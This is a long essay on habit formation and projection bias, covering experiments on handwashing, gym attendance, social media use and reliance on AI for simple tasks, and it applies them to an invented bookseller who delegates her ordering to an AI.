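In February all four Ruths still have the AI. One foresaw this and is content, one did not expect her tastes to change, one intends to go back to ordering herself but gives in every Monday at the counter, and one has not thought about it since November. The record of who placed the orders is the same in all four cases, so a researcher can tell them apart only by changing something and watching what Ruth does. The table shows what each theory predicts if the AI's price rises, with or without warning, if something disrupts her Monday routine, or if someone offers her a contract that shuts the AI off on a fixed date.

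| Theory | Price rise announced in advance | Price rise without warning | Disrupted routine | Binding return date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Orders by hand more before the rise | Cuts back, and further over time | Little effect if short | No use for it |
| Projection bias (α between 0 and 1) | The same, but too little | Cuts back, and further over time | Little effect if short | Sees little need |
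| Myopic habit | No change until the rise | Cuts back, and further over time | Little effect if short | Sees no need |
| Cue-triggered behaviour | Prepares, partly by avoiding the cue | Weak response while the cue is there | Resumes control if the cue is gone | Accepts, and may pay for it |
| Automatic habit | No change until something makes her compare | None until she notices | Compares, and may resume control | Sees no need |

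A researcher learns little when Ruth turns down the binding date, because she could be foresighted and trust herself to carry out her plan, or myopic and see no danger. The researcher learns more if she accepts it. Becker and Murphy contrast their theory with accounts in which a person has two selves, one of which might join Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. In their theory, an addict follows one consistent plan, so a binding date could only take away his freedom to respond to surprises. Someone who pays for a binding date expects to want the wrong thing or to put off doing the right thing.

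An early response to an announcement is evidence against complete myopia, but it does not establish perfect foresight. If Ruth's α were 0.5, she would foresee half of the effect of delegating on her tastes, so she would also start adjusting early, though by less than she should. An early response does not rule out present bias either. Dragone and Raggi (2020) note in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* that when economists added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model, people in the model still responded to announced changes, in a pattern too similar to the original for a sharp test between the two versions.

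### Rational addiction to milk

For years economists looked for foresight in sales figures. The usual test explains consumption in one year, c(t), by consumption in the years on either side:

c(t) = θ·c(t−1) + βθ·c(t+1) + δ·p(t)

In this equation p(t) is the current price and δ is now the effect of price on consumption. A positive θ indicates a habit, and a positive weight on next year's consumption indicates foresight, because someone who expects to smoke more next year has a reason to smoke more this year. The ratio of the two weights gives β, which measures how much people care about next year relative to this one. Most studies of smoking and drinking that used this test supported rational addiction.

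Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, tested for rational addiction to goods that nobody is addicted to. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive, and in the Canadian data milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. Using simulated data, they found that such false positives are likely whenever sales change slowly. Anything that keeps sales steady from year to year, such as the number of children in a country, makes next year's sales a good predictor of this year's, even if no buyer looks ahead. They concluded that such sales data often can't be used to distinguish rational addiction from simple persistence.

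Dragone and Raggi replied that the equation was at fault. They replaced next year's consumption with future prices and reran it on the same Canadian data. Milk now looked like a habit without foresight, while cigarettes still fitted rational addiction. This answers the statistical objection fairly well, but the new equation tests foresight only if buyers knew the future prices.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, came closer by using tax increases that American states had passed but not yet put into effect. They found the earlier results very fragile, but cigarette consumption did fall once an increase had been passed. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, object that nobody can check whether the smokers had heard of the tax. Smokers can also stock up before a tax increase, which raises sales when foresight should reduce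 smoking. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who hears of a change, make sure those people understand it, and measure the behaviour itself. Handwashing also has the advantage that it cannot be stockpiled.

### Soap dispensers in West Bengal

Hussam and colleagues worked with 2,943 households in 105 villages in Birbhum district, West Bengal. Almost every household owned soap, and 79% of mothers said unprompted that it cleans off germs, but only 14% said they used it before eating. When asked why not, 57% of households said, also unprompted, that they did not have the habit.

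The researchers fixed a locked soap dispenser to the wall near where the family ate. A hidden sensor recorded the time of every press to the second, so the researchers did not have to rely on what people said or how they behaved in front of a visitor. They counted an evening if somebody pressed the dispenser at least once around the family's usual dinner time. Surveyors came every two weeks to refill the soap and collect the data.

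The experiment randomly assigned villages to test either monitoring or incentives. In the monitoring villages, some households received only a dispenser. For others, a surveyor also reported how they had done on each day and marked it on a calendar in front of the mother. In the incentive villages, households with a dispenser earned a ticket for every evening they washed their hands, and could exchange tickets for household goods and things for their children. Some later earned three tickets an evening instead of one. Both groups of villages also had control households without a dispenser.

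To test foresight, the researchers varied how much warning households had. Two weeks after installing the dispensers, they told some households that monitoring would begin in 54 days, and told some ticket households that their tickets would triple on that date. The surveyors circled the date on the family's calendar, wrote it on a sticker on the dispenser and repeated it at each visit. Other households learned of the same change only on the day it happened. A household that knew about the change in advance and understood its own habits had a reason to start washing right away, so that washing would be easier by the time the change came.

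Everyone knew from the start that a lottery would decide who got the new service or the extra tickets. Otherwise, the chosen families might have taken their selection as a sign that handwashing mattered more than they had thought, and washed more for that reason.

Both monitoring and tickets increased handwashing. According to Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*, households with only a dispenser used soap on 36% of evenings, those with monitoring on 45%, and those with tickets on 62%. Tripling the tickets for two months added little, raising handwashing by 2 percentage points overall and by 5 once families had received the extra tickets.

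### Which kind of notice changed behaviour

Households expecting to be monitored began washing more before the monitoring started. They washed on 5.2 percentage points more evenings than households expecting nothing over the whole notice period, and on 8 points (39%) more in the last three weeks. Households expecting triple tickets did not wash measurably more, and the small difference shrank as the date approached. In *Rational Habit Formation*, the published version of the study, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) concluded that people are rational about this habit.

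The researchers explain the contrast by what each group had to prepare for. Monitoring changed behaviour a good deal once it began and triple tickets hardly did, so a foresighted household would have prepared only for monitoring. This is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for foresight comes only from the monitoring comparison, and the ticket comparison is uninformative. The ticket households also seem to have been slow to act on promises in general. The surveyors offered them their first tickets on the day the dispensers arrived, but the households began washing more only when they received some, about a month later.

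The early response of eight points is a little surprising because it is about as large as the increase that monitoring itself added once it began. A family that is only preparing has less reason to wash than one whose results will go up on the calendar, so one would expect the early response to be smaller. Perhaps some households thought that the surveyors were already watching. Hussam and colleagues consider this unlikely, because three weeks before the date they had shown every household with a dispenser a video explaining its position and asked questions to check that people had understood. Households awaiting monitoring also washed much more on days when surveyors visited and then slipped back, whereas households under monitoring kept improving between visits.

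Those jumps on visit days could equally mean that the word "monitoring" had reminded people of handwashing. Hussam and colleagues reply that a visit reminds everyone, and that households awaiting monitoring washed more than the dispenser-only households even on those days. The ticket households are some evidence against the reminder explanation, since they had the same circled date and sticker and did not respond. But they were already earning a ticket every evening, so another reminder may have made little difference to them.

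If the early washers were forming a habit, we would expect them to keep washing more often later. During the monitoring, the share of evenings on which they washed was 3.1 percentage points higher than in households that had no warning. A month after the monitoring ended, the gap was 1.8 points. Neither gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, which is consistent with a head start that had mostly faded or was never large.

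Even with these doubts, the handwashing experiment is the strongest evidence that people can foresee their own habits. Completely myopic households would have had no reason to begin early. We don't know how much the households in the experiment foresaw, because they would have responded in the same direction whether α was 0.5 or 0. To estimate α, the researchers would have had to ask families how easy they expected washing to feel some months later. The only forecast the surveyors asked for was how many days the family would wash in the coming week.

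### After the rewards stopped

Use of the dispensers dropped abruptly when the tickets and reports ended, but the households that had received them still washed more often than households that had only ever had a dispenser. In the following month, the share of evenings on which former ticket households washed was 22.5 percentage points higher, and over the next two months it was 12 points higher. For former monitoring households, the difference was 9.6 points in the first month. The benefit of tripling the tickets had disappeared by the second month.

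Hussam and colleagues put the continued handwashing down to habit because the evidence didn't support two other explanations. One was that families had learned how to use the dispenser, but use had settled within about ten days, before the researchers told anyone about the coming changes. The other was that families had noticed their children were healthier. Children in homes with a dispenser, with or without incentives, did have 38% fewer days of diarrhoea than children in homes without one, but families whose children gained most were no more likely to keep washing than families whose children gained little.

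However, the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022) reports that the former ticket households fell back to the level of the dispenser-only households, then washed nearly twice as often when winter returned. Nine months after the tickets stopped, the gap was 16 points. A habit stock that had faded to nothing could not have produced this gap, because the stock grows only with use and both groups would have entered the winter alike. Reshmaan Hussam suggested to Science News that a child's sniffles may have set off the habit again, which is close to Laibson's theory. Some families may also have remembered that soap had helped the winter before.

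If delegation works in the same way, a habit that seems gone may return with the season. Ruth might take her orders back in February, enjoy handling them all summer, and hand them over again at the first sign of the Christmas rush without making a new decision. Her old interest could likewise revive when the spring catalogues arrive. Neither would happen in a model with a single stock that only grows and fades.

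The families in West Bengal also had an easier prediction to make than Ruth does. Most of them already thought the habit was worth having, they had a word for what they lacked, and the researchers had taught them to tie washing to dinner. They had to foresee only that practice would make washing easier, whereas Ruth has to foresee that she will lose interest in something while she isn't doing it, when she has good reason to think about Christmas instead.

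Researchers could run a similar test on people who delegate to AI by telling a random group of users that the system will become expensive in eight weeks, then measuring whether they begin doing more of the work themselves before then. Experimenters have since used advance notice this way with social media. The results would be harder to interpret with AI, because a user who starts early may be trying to recover a lost skill rather than a lost taste. Hussam and colleagues did not have this problem, since 99% of their households already rinsed their hands with water before meals and all of them knew how to use soap. A test with AI would need a task that takes almost as little skill, such as choosing what to cook.

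## Gym attendance and social media: experiments that asked people to predict their own habits

In two American experiments, one on gym attendance and one on social media, researchers paid people to change a habit, asked them to predict how they would behave once the payments stopped, and then recorded what they did. The researchers in West Bengal did not ask families for a similar forecast of how easy handwashing would feel some months later.

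### A month of paid gym visits

In 2009 Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy reported that people they had paid $100 to visit a gym eight times in a month kept going more often after the money stopped. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the experiment and also asked participants to predict their own attendance. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they did not regularly use a gym, and analysed the 111 with complete data.

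In the first week, everyone could earn $25 by going to the gym once, so that unfamiliarity with it wouldn't keep anyone away later. Over the next four weeks, the 54 people in the treatment group could earn another $100 by going twice a week, and 43 of them did. The 57 people in the control group weren't offered the $100. Everyone had to swipe a card to enter the gym, so the researchers had attendance records for 17 months.

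Participants predicted their gym attendance twice, just before the paid month and just after it. Both predictions covered the same five weeks, which began a week after the paid month ended. Asking people how often they will exercise gives them no reason to answer carefully, so Acland and Levy also used coupons. Each coupon paid its holder a set amount, from $1 to $7, for every day they went to the gym in a particular week. Participants chose between a coupon and various sums of money, then said how often they would go if they held the coupon. Someone who would give up a $3 coupon for $9 but no less presumably expects to go about three times.

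As published, the results showed a small habit. In the eight weeks after the paid month, the treatment raised attendance by 0.188 visits a week relative to the control group. That is only about one extra visit every five weeks, but it roughly doubled the treatment group's average attendance. Almost nobody went during the winter break, and afterwards the two groups no longer differed significantly.

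Acland and Levy tested whether people had foreseen the habit by looking at how their forecasts changed over the month. Comparing forecasts with attendance was not enough, because both groups' forecasts were much too high. If the treatment group had expected to form a habit, they would have allowed for it in their first forecast, and their forecasts would then have changed by as much as the control group's. If the habit had surprised them, they would have raised their forecasts relative to the control group's after experiencing it.

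The results fitted the second possibility. For weeks without a coupon, the control group lowered their forecasts by 0.42 visits a week, while the treatment group hardly changed theirs. Acland and Levy concluded that people had formed a habit without predicting it. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the habit made each visit worth $2.60 more to people, who had predicted only $0.16 of this increase. These figures give an α of 0.94, which is close to assuming no change.

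Acland and Levy acknowledged that something other than taste might have changed. Some people may have learned that the gym was more pleasant than they had thought, or made friends there. Others may have known that exercise becomes a habit but doubted they would go often enough to form one.

### The correction

März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, showed that Acland and Levy had misreported the estimates behind their finding that participants formed a habit they had not foreseen. The correct estimates do not confirm that the payments had any lasting effect on attendance. März concluded that no habit had formed, so participants had been right not to predict one. Acland and Levy do not appear to have published a reply.

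Without a habit, the experiment gives no information about α, and any error in the forecasts must have come from something else.

The evidence that no habit formed at all is weaker. Even the published estimate was only about twice its standard error, so an experiment of this size could easily have missed a habit of one extra visit every ten weeks. But larger studies have also had trouble finding a habit. In *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) offered some of 836 new members of a private gym a reward worth $30 or $60 for going at least nine times in their first six weeks. The rewards raised attendance moderately during those weeks but had no effect afterwards. In *Does Loss Aversion Beat Procrastination?*, März (2017) found in an experiment that people formed a habit only when they stood to lose money by staying away,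 and not when they could gain the same money by going.

The correction also changes how to interpret the treatment group's second forecast. If attendance did not stay higher, people who had just finished a month of paid visits expected a lasting effect that did not occur. They may have taken that month as a sign that they had become regular gym-goers. Ruth could make the same mistake if she chose her own stock for a month because the AI was out of service, then concluded that she had gone back to choosing it herself for good.

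### Why people expected to exercise so much

März's objection does not apply to by far the largest finding in the experiment, which is that participants overestimated how often they would go to the gym. Before the paid month, they predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they went on to make, depending on the group and the coupon. After it, they still predicted two to four times as many. The control group also overestimated, so failing to foresee the effect of the $100 does not explain the error. Carrera and colleagues also found that new gym members, who had joined without any researcher asking them to, were substantially overconfident about how often they would go.

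Acland and Levy attribute the error to present bias that people did not know they had. When the evening comes, the effort of going to the gym matters more to people than they expected when they made the plan. People who knew this about themselves would allow for the evenings when they would stay at home and so forecast correctly, but people who don't know it forecast the visits they now think they ought to make.

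The values participants placed on the coupons provide some support for this. A person who foresees her own reluctance should value a coupon at more than the money she expects to earn from it, because it will also push her to go. Participants valued the coupons at slightly less than they expected to earn. A dislike of risk could explain this, but Acland and Levy measured people's attitudes to risk and found no connection. Participants seem not to have thought they needed a push.

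Present bias may not be the whole explanation. Participants lowered their forecasts by about three-quarters of a visit a week between the first meeting and the second. The fall was just as large when the researchers compared only forecasts made five weeks ahead, so it was not caused by the weeks in question being closer. Students may have overestimated at the start of term how much free time they would have. Acland and Levy also mention in a footnote that students may have been keen on exercise in September and projected their enthusiasm onto November. That would be projection bias, but about a passing mood rather than a habit. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

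It matters for Ruth which one is right. Taking back the order in February resembles a gym visit, since it means a tedious evening now for benefits later. If she is like the Berkeley students, she will overestimate how likely she is to do it even if delegating has no effect on her tastes. So if she said in October that she would take the order back and had not done so by February, a researcher could not conclude that she had misjudged her tastes. The researcher would need a control group of booksellers who had made similar plans without delegating for long, to subtract the optimism that she and they share.

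### Paying people to use social media less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) did this kind of subtraction in a much larger experiment, on a behaviour that proved clearly habit-forming. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and they analysed data from 1,933 of them. An app recorded what was on each person's phone screen every five seconds. The researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which initially averaged 153 minutes a day.

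The experiment ran in three-week periods. After the first, the researchers told a randomly chosen quarter of the participants that they would receive a bonus for cutting down, but only during the third. The bonus was $2.50 for each hour saved, up to $150. The researchers measured savings against each person's use before the announcement, so nobody could earn more by scrolling extra before the bonus period began. Participants had to answer a question correctly to show that they had understood, and those due to receive the bonus got three text messages reminding them of the dates.

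During the paid weeks, the bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. People who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. One would expect this gradual fading from a habit stock. The researchers estimated that each one-minute cut in daily use over three weeks reduced daily use by about a third of a minute over the next three.

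Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that other things could have produced the same pattern. A person who leaves Facebook for three weeks may return to find that friends have stopped writing to her, which would be a change in her circumstances rather than her taste. But the effect on later behaviour was much more clearly established than any in the gym experiments, so there was a change in behaviour for people to predict.

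### Correct forecasts without preparation

Participants predicted the bonus's effects well, both while it was paid and afterwards. When the researchers first described the bonus, people expected it to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, and the actual reduction was 56. Just before the paid weeks began, the researchers asked everyone to predict their use in those weeks and in the six weeks afterwards, and promised a small reward if a randomly chosen forecast came within 15 minutes of actual use. Those about to receive the bonus predicted that they would still use the apps less than the others after it ended, and the predicted gap was about as large as the actual gap or slightly larger.

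These forecasts resemble Ruth's in October. The participants were about to give up much of a familiar activity for a limited time and had to predict how much of it they would want afterwards. On average, their predictions were right. If they had projected their present tastes onto the future, they would have expected to return immediately to their old level of use.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether people would act on this knowledge by cutting down during the three weeks of notice to weaken the habit in advance. They calculated that people who fully accounted for the habit would have reduced their use of the apps by about 16 minutes a day in the second half of the notice period. Participants actually reduced it by 2 minutes a day, or 12% of that amount.

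Over the whole notice period the reduction was larger, at 5 minutes a day, but most of it came in the first half. People who were preparing for the paid weeks should have cut down more as the date approached. The bonus group had also been using the apps slightly less than the others before hearing about the bonus, so part of the early drop may have been chance. The researchers therefore left out the first half when they estimated α. Their estimate was about 0.9, meaning that people acted as though they took account of only a tenth of the habit.

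People in the social media experiment failed to prepare for the bonus, even though it cut their use by more than a third. In the handwashing experiment, one group of households also failed to prepare for a reward, but that reward hardly changed their behaviour when it came, so they had little to prepare for.

### Inattention and misprediction

So the same people would have an α of about 0 judging by their forecasts and about 0.9 judging by their behaviour. Allcott and colleagues describe them as "aware of but inattentive to habit formation", and changed Loewenstein and colleagues' original model of projection bias to allow for this. In the original model, a person believes a mistaken forecast and acts on it. In the new one, she forecasts her future use correctly but chooses as though her habits will stay as they are.

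In Ruth's invented example, she will prefer the AI by £6.60 a week after eight weeks of delegating. If she mispredicts her tastes with an α of 0.9, she will say in October that she expects to prefer ordering by hand by about £8.30, and will delegate on that basis. If she is instead inattentive to the same degree, she will predict her preference correctly when asked, but still sign up for the AI as though she were going to prefer ordering by hand by £8.30, because she does not think about how delegating will affect her while deciding what to do about Christmas.

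Other evidence of projection bias may need re-examining for the same reason. Allcott and colleagues ask whether people who buy convertibles on sunny days hold different beliefs about how often they will drive them. Such a buyer might give a sensible estimate if asked. Purchase data alone can't show what buyers believe, and most studies of projection bias outside the laboratory have used purchase data.

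People might also have failed to prepare because they had little to gain. If somebody had cut her use by 16 minutes a day during the notice period, her weaker habit would have reduced it by another five or six minutes a day in the paid weeks. At $2.50 an hour, that is less than $5 over the three weeks, before subtracting the value of whatever she missed by cutting down early. Ignoring such a small sum may have been a reasonable way to save trouble, and people might prepare more when they have more to lose from a habit.

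The reminders may also have discouraged people from preparing. To prevent confusion, the text messages included a note that there was no bonus for changing screen time before the start date. Someone could have read this as advice to wait.

Present bias could also have contributed, since preparing means giving something up now for a benefit some weeks later, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Acland and Levy use the example of a person who gives later benefits 70% as much weight as immediate ones. Such a person would presumably still make a good part of the early reduction, but participants made only an eighth of it.

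If inattention is the main problem, asking Ruth for a forecast in October will show that she knows what is coming, but it may not change what she does. At the start of the notice period, Allcott and colleagues asked participants to predict their use over the next nine weeks, including the three weeks after the payments, and the participants still did not prepare. Nobody asked them whether cutting down now would make it easier later. A question tied more closely to the decision might work better. For example, the AI company could ask Ruth how many weeks she thinks it will be until she no longer wants the orders back, and offer to end the arrangement a week before then.

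### Limits that people set for themselves

The second part of the experiment tested self-control. The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Some of these participants were also due to receive the bonus. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when someone reached it. Most people with the tool could get more time only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and some could not get more at all.

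People weren't paid to use the tool, but it reduced their app use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In the last three weeks, 78% of those who had it still had limits strict enough to affect them. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. They evidently knew they would be tempted to use the apps more than they wanted, unlike the people at the gym, who seemed to see no need for a push.

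Even so, participants slightly underestimated the temptation. Those who had neither the bonus nor the tool used the apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of 4%, although the researchers had shown them their use over the previous three weeks just before asking for the prediction.

Allcott and colleagues used both parts of the experiment to estimate how much social media use comes from self-control problems. A bonus of $2.50 an hour had cut use by 56 minutes a day, and the limits had cut it by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If the response is proportional, the limits removed a temptation as strong as a payment of $1.09 an hour. Removing it would have a larger effect over the long run, because using the apps less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. In their model, this roughly doubles the reduction, from 24 minutes to 48, or 31% of the 153 minutes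 a day that people started with.

The 31% figure therefore depends on the model as well as on the experiment. It assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes it too low, and most of the other assumptions the researchers tried gave larger figures. But the model also implies that the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as the habit weakened. Instead it shrank slightly, perhaps because people gradually lost the will to enforce their limits. The participants were also not typical of American adults, and the study took place in the first months of the pandemic. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that short videos have become far more popular since then, which may have changed the kind and degree of addiction.

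Because a habit makes self-control problems worse, Ruth's two possible errors could also reinforce each other. Suppose that in February she still wants to take the order back but puts it off for a few Mondays because she is tired. Each of those Mondays adds to her habit of delegating, and by April she may no longer want the order back. Someone who first observed her in April would see only her changed taste, not the procrastination that led to it.

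### From gyms and phones to delegation

People predicted several times as many gym visits as they made, but their predictions of social media use were off by only 4%. The gym participants were predicting that they would start doing something they had hardly done before, while the phone users were predicting that they would carry on much as usual and had their recent figures in front of them. By February, Ruth will be used to leaving the ordering to the AI, and doing it by hand will be a break from routine, so her forecast is more like the gym forecasts. She is likely to be too confident that she will go back to ordering by hand.

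The bonus group's forecasts are more encouraging, because its members foresaw the effect of a change in their routine. But many of them probably welcomed the prospect of losing interest in social media. In the survey before the experiment, more than half said they used their phones too much, and almost nobody said too little. Ruth, however, likes choosing her books and does not want to lose interest in it. People may find it easier to foresee a change of taste they hope for than one they would regret, and neither experiment tested a change people would regret.

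Delegation also differs from going to the gym and using social media because the task still gets done after the person stops doing it. Someone who stops scrolling has an empty hour in the evening, and someone who stops going to the gym may find stairs harder to climb. When Ruth stops ordering the books herself, they still arrive on Thursday, so little may remind her that she has given anything up. If inattention was a problem even for people who received text messages about their habit, it could be a larger one for her.

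Unlike people who give up Instagram, she is also handing over judgment. Over the winter she learns how well the AI chooses, and she may become worse at choosing for herself. People who spend three weeks away from social media still know how to use it, and no system has been using it for them that they could compare themselves with. So the lasting effect of the bonus is easier to interpret as a change of taste than a similar effect would be after delegation.

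The closest experiment with AI took the AI away rather than introducing it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid 306 of them to go without AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked the common assistants' websites.

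Two weeks after the longer ban ended, people who had been under it reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the control group. They also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, a difference that was not present when the ban ended. This might mean that a break from AI revives the wish to do things oneself. However, about half of the participants also shared their ChatGPT usage records, which showed no significant difference between the groups. After two weeks in a study about giving up AI, people may think they use it less than they do, or want to give that impression.

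The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those who would have missed it most never took part. Zhao and colleagues report no forecasts. If they had asked participants at the outset to predict their ChatGPT use two weeks after the ban, they could have compared the two groups' predictions with the usage records, as Allcott and colleagues did for social media.

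## Predicted and actual use of AI on simple tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, came closer than Zhao and colleagues to testing people's forecasts of their own AI use, though few people would think of using AI for such small tasks as delegation. They ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 American participants. They devised twelve kinds of task, each with an easy and a harder version. The easy tasks included adding 27 and 56 and naming the colour made by mixing white and black, while a harder one was adding seven numbers. Nearly anyone could do even the harder versions alone in under five minutes.

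### What people said they preferred and what others did

Yu and colleagues measured actual use by giving 498 people four tasks each, with an optional chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o below the answer space. A separate group read the tasks without doing them and said whether they would prefer to do each one independently or with help from an AI model.

The people who only read the tasks chose AI for 33% of them, while the people who did the tasks used it on 47%. The figures were 46% and 57% on the harder versions, and 20% and 38% on the easy ones. Hardly anyone said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those who had to find one used AI. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

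Some people used AI on every task (17.5%) and some on no tasks (20.7%). The gap between stated and actual use remained when both groups were excluded, but it was no longer clearly wider for easy tasks.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI, but the researchers asked participants what they would prefer to do rather than what they expected to do. Someone might prefer to add 27 and 56 in her head and still know that she would probably type the sum into a chat window if it were in front of her. One participant in a later study said that using AI felt like cheating, and people who feel that way may say they would rather not use it. The gym-goers at Berkeley may likewise have predicted the number of visits they thought they ought to make.

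Because the preferences and the behaviour came from different people, the comparison can't show that any individual was wrong about herself. Yu and colleagues used separate groups because someone who has just said she would work alone may do so to be consistent. Both groups were representative samples of American adults, so their averages should be comparable. Their situations were less comparable, because only the people doing the tasks had a chat window in view. The researchers also counted a task as AI use if someone typed at least one prompt, so a person who added up the numbers herself and then asked the AI to check her answer would count as using AI even though she had not delegated the sum.

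People's exaggerated ideas of AI's benefits, which Yu and colleagues later documented, also can't explain the gap by themselves. They might explain why people use AI to add two numbers, but the people stating a preference presumably had the same ideas and still chose AI less often.

Part of the gap may come from something more like Ruth's mistake. Each person did four tasks in a row, and someone who turned to AI for a hard task may have kept using it for the easy one that followed. People reading a list of tasks would probably not think of this. Comparing stated preferences with what people did on their first task alone would show how much of the gap arose this way.

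### Time saved and effort saved

Yu and colleagues asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need, both alone and with help. For some, the helper was AI, and for others it was a highly intelligent fellow participant. Another 1,001 people then did four tasks each, randomly assigned either to work alone or to prompt the AI at least once per task. The effort scores average five ratings from 1 to 7, such as how mentally demanding the task was and how hard the person had to work.

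| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Effort working alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance. On easy tasks, AI made them about 10 seconds slower. They predicted their own speed without AI about right but underestimated how long they would take with it, mainly because typing a prompt took 49 seconds on average. They expected help from a person to save only about 11 seconds. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports a similar result with 1,237 people. Experienced software developers have also overestimated how much time AI saves them in their own work.

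The time result depends on the technology. People had to describe each task to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window. Ruth's AI places the order without a prompt, so it does save her an evening.

Yu and colleagues' participants made the opposite mistake about effort, predicting the effort of using AI almost exactly but overestimating the effort of working alone. They expected AI to reduce their effort by 0.90 points, but it reduced it by 0.62, so they overestimated the reduction by about 45%. This matters to anyone deciding whether to resume control, because a person who has been delegating knows what using the AI is like but has to imagine working without it.

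As an invented example, suppose the AI saves Ruth effort worth £10 a week to her, and choosing the books herself is worth £12 a week. She would be £2 a week better off ordering by hand. If she overestimates the effort by 45%, she will think the AI saves her £14.50 a week and keep it. She could make this mistake even if her tastes, her skill and the quality of the AI had not changed. It would add to her mistake in December in the worked example, when she underestimates how much she would come to enjoy ordering by hand again.

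In Yu and colleagues' randomised comparison, using AI on simple tasks reduced effort by about a quarter. They nevertheless describe such use as inefficient, on the grounds that it gives no meaningful savings of time or effort. The evidence against a saving comes from participants who were free to choose whether to use AI. Among them, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99). But they may well have turned to AI for the tasks they found hardest, so the randomised comparison is more reliable. A person who uses AI to spare herself some thought therefore does save effort, though less than she expects.

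Projection bias does not readily explain why people overestimate the effort of working alone. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) applies Loewenstein and colleagues' model to work that becomes more tiresome the longer it lasts. In that model, people judge future work by how tired of it they are now, so someone who has not yet started should underestimate the effort, but the people who made predictions in Yu and colleagues' study overestimated it. Tiredness could still affect Ruth, who has to decide on Monday evening, after a day in the shop. If that day has the same effect as a day with the catalogues, the thought of ordering by hand will put her off more than it would on Sunday morning.

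It is also unclear how far the finding applies beyond small tasks in an online survey. In *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?* (Kaplan, Winslow and colleagues, 2020), 214 workers predicted how they would feel during 767 tasks in their own jobs, then reported how they had felt. They did not generally expect tasks to be more unpleasant than they were. They rated feelings such as anxiety and tiredness rather than effort, but tiredness is close to effort. People may be better at predicting work they do regularly. Ruth has ordered books for years, which should help her in October, but by February she will be relying on four-month-old memories.

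The actual effort of resuming control may also be higher than 2.36, because the people who worked alone were not returning to the work after using an AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had been getting answers directly from AI were more likely to give up on later problems, so the work may feel harder to someone who has been delegating it.

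### The carryover effect

In their last study, Yu and colleagues tested whether using AI makes people more likely to choose it again. They randomly assigned 592 people to five groups. Two groups did a pair of tasks with AI, one group doing easy tasks and the other harder ones. Two more groups did the same tasks alone. The fifth, a control group, filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

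People who began with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who began alone. The starting condition was randomly assigned, so the difference must be a carryover effect, meaning that having just used AI made people more likely to choose it. The effect appeared whether the first tasks were easy or harder.

Psychologists had found similar effects with older tools. Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin had people answer difficult trivia questions either from memory or with Google, then let them choose how to answer easier ones. According to Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading*, those who had started with Google were more likely to use it again, and 30% of them never tried to answer an easy question from memory. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people first had to use either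 reminders or their own memory, and mostly kept to the same method once they could choose. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which people planning routes on easy maps used a pen more if they had done difficult maps first.

The two groups that began alone used AI about as often as the control group. People in those groups had not used AI earlier in the session, so working alone had no carryover to undo. The result therefore leaves open whether ordering by hand now and then would keep Ruth from drifting towards the AI. To test that, researchers would need to have people use AI first, then work alone for a while, and then choose whether to use AI again.

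### What could cause the carryover

Yu and colleagues measured the carryover within minutes, after only two tasks. A habit stock that grows over weeks would hardly have changed by then, so the carryover is weak evidence that people had already begun to lose their taste for working alone. They acknowledge that it could be due to inertia, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of the outcome.

Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016) isolated the tendency to stay with an earlier choice in a game with 45 students, reported in *Inertia and Decision Making*. Each student drew a ball from one of two urns, won money if it was the right colour, and then chose an urn for a second draw. The contents of the urns made it best to stay after a win and switch after a loss. Students chose wrongly 10% of the time when staying was best and 22% when switching was best. The tendency to stay was clearer when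 they had chosen the first urn themselves.

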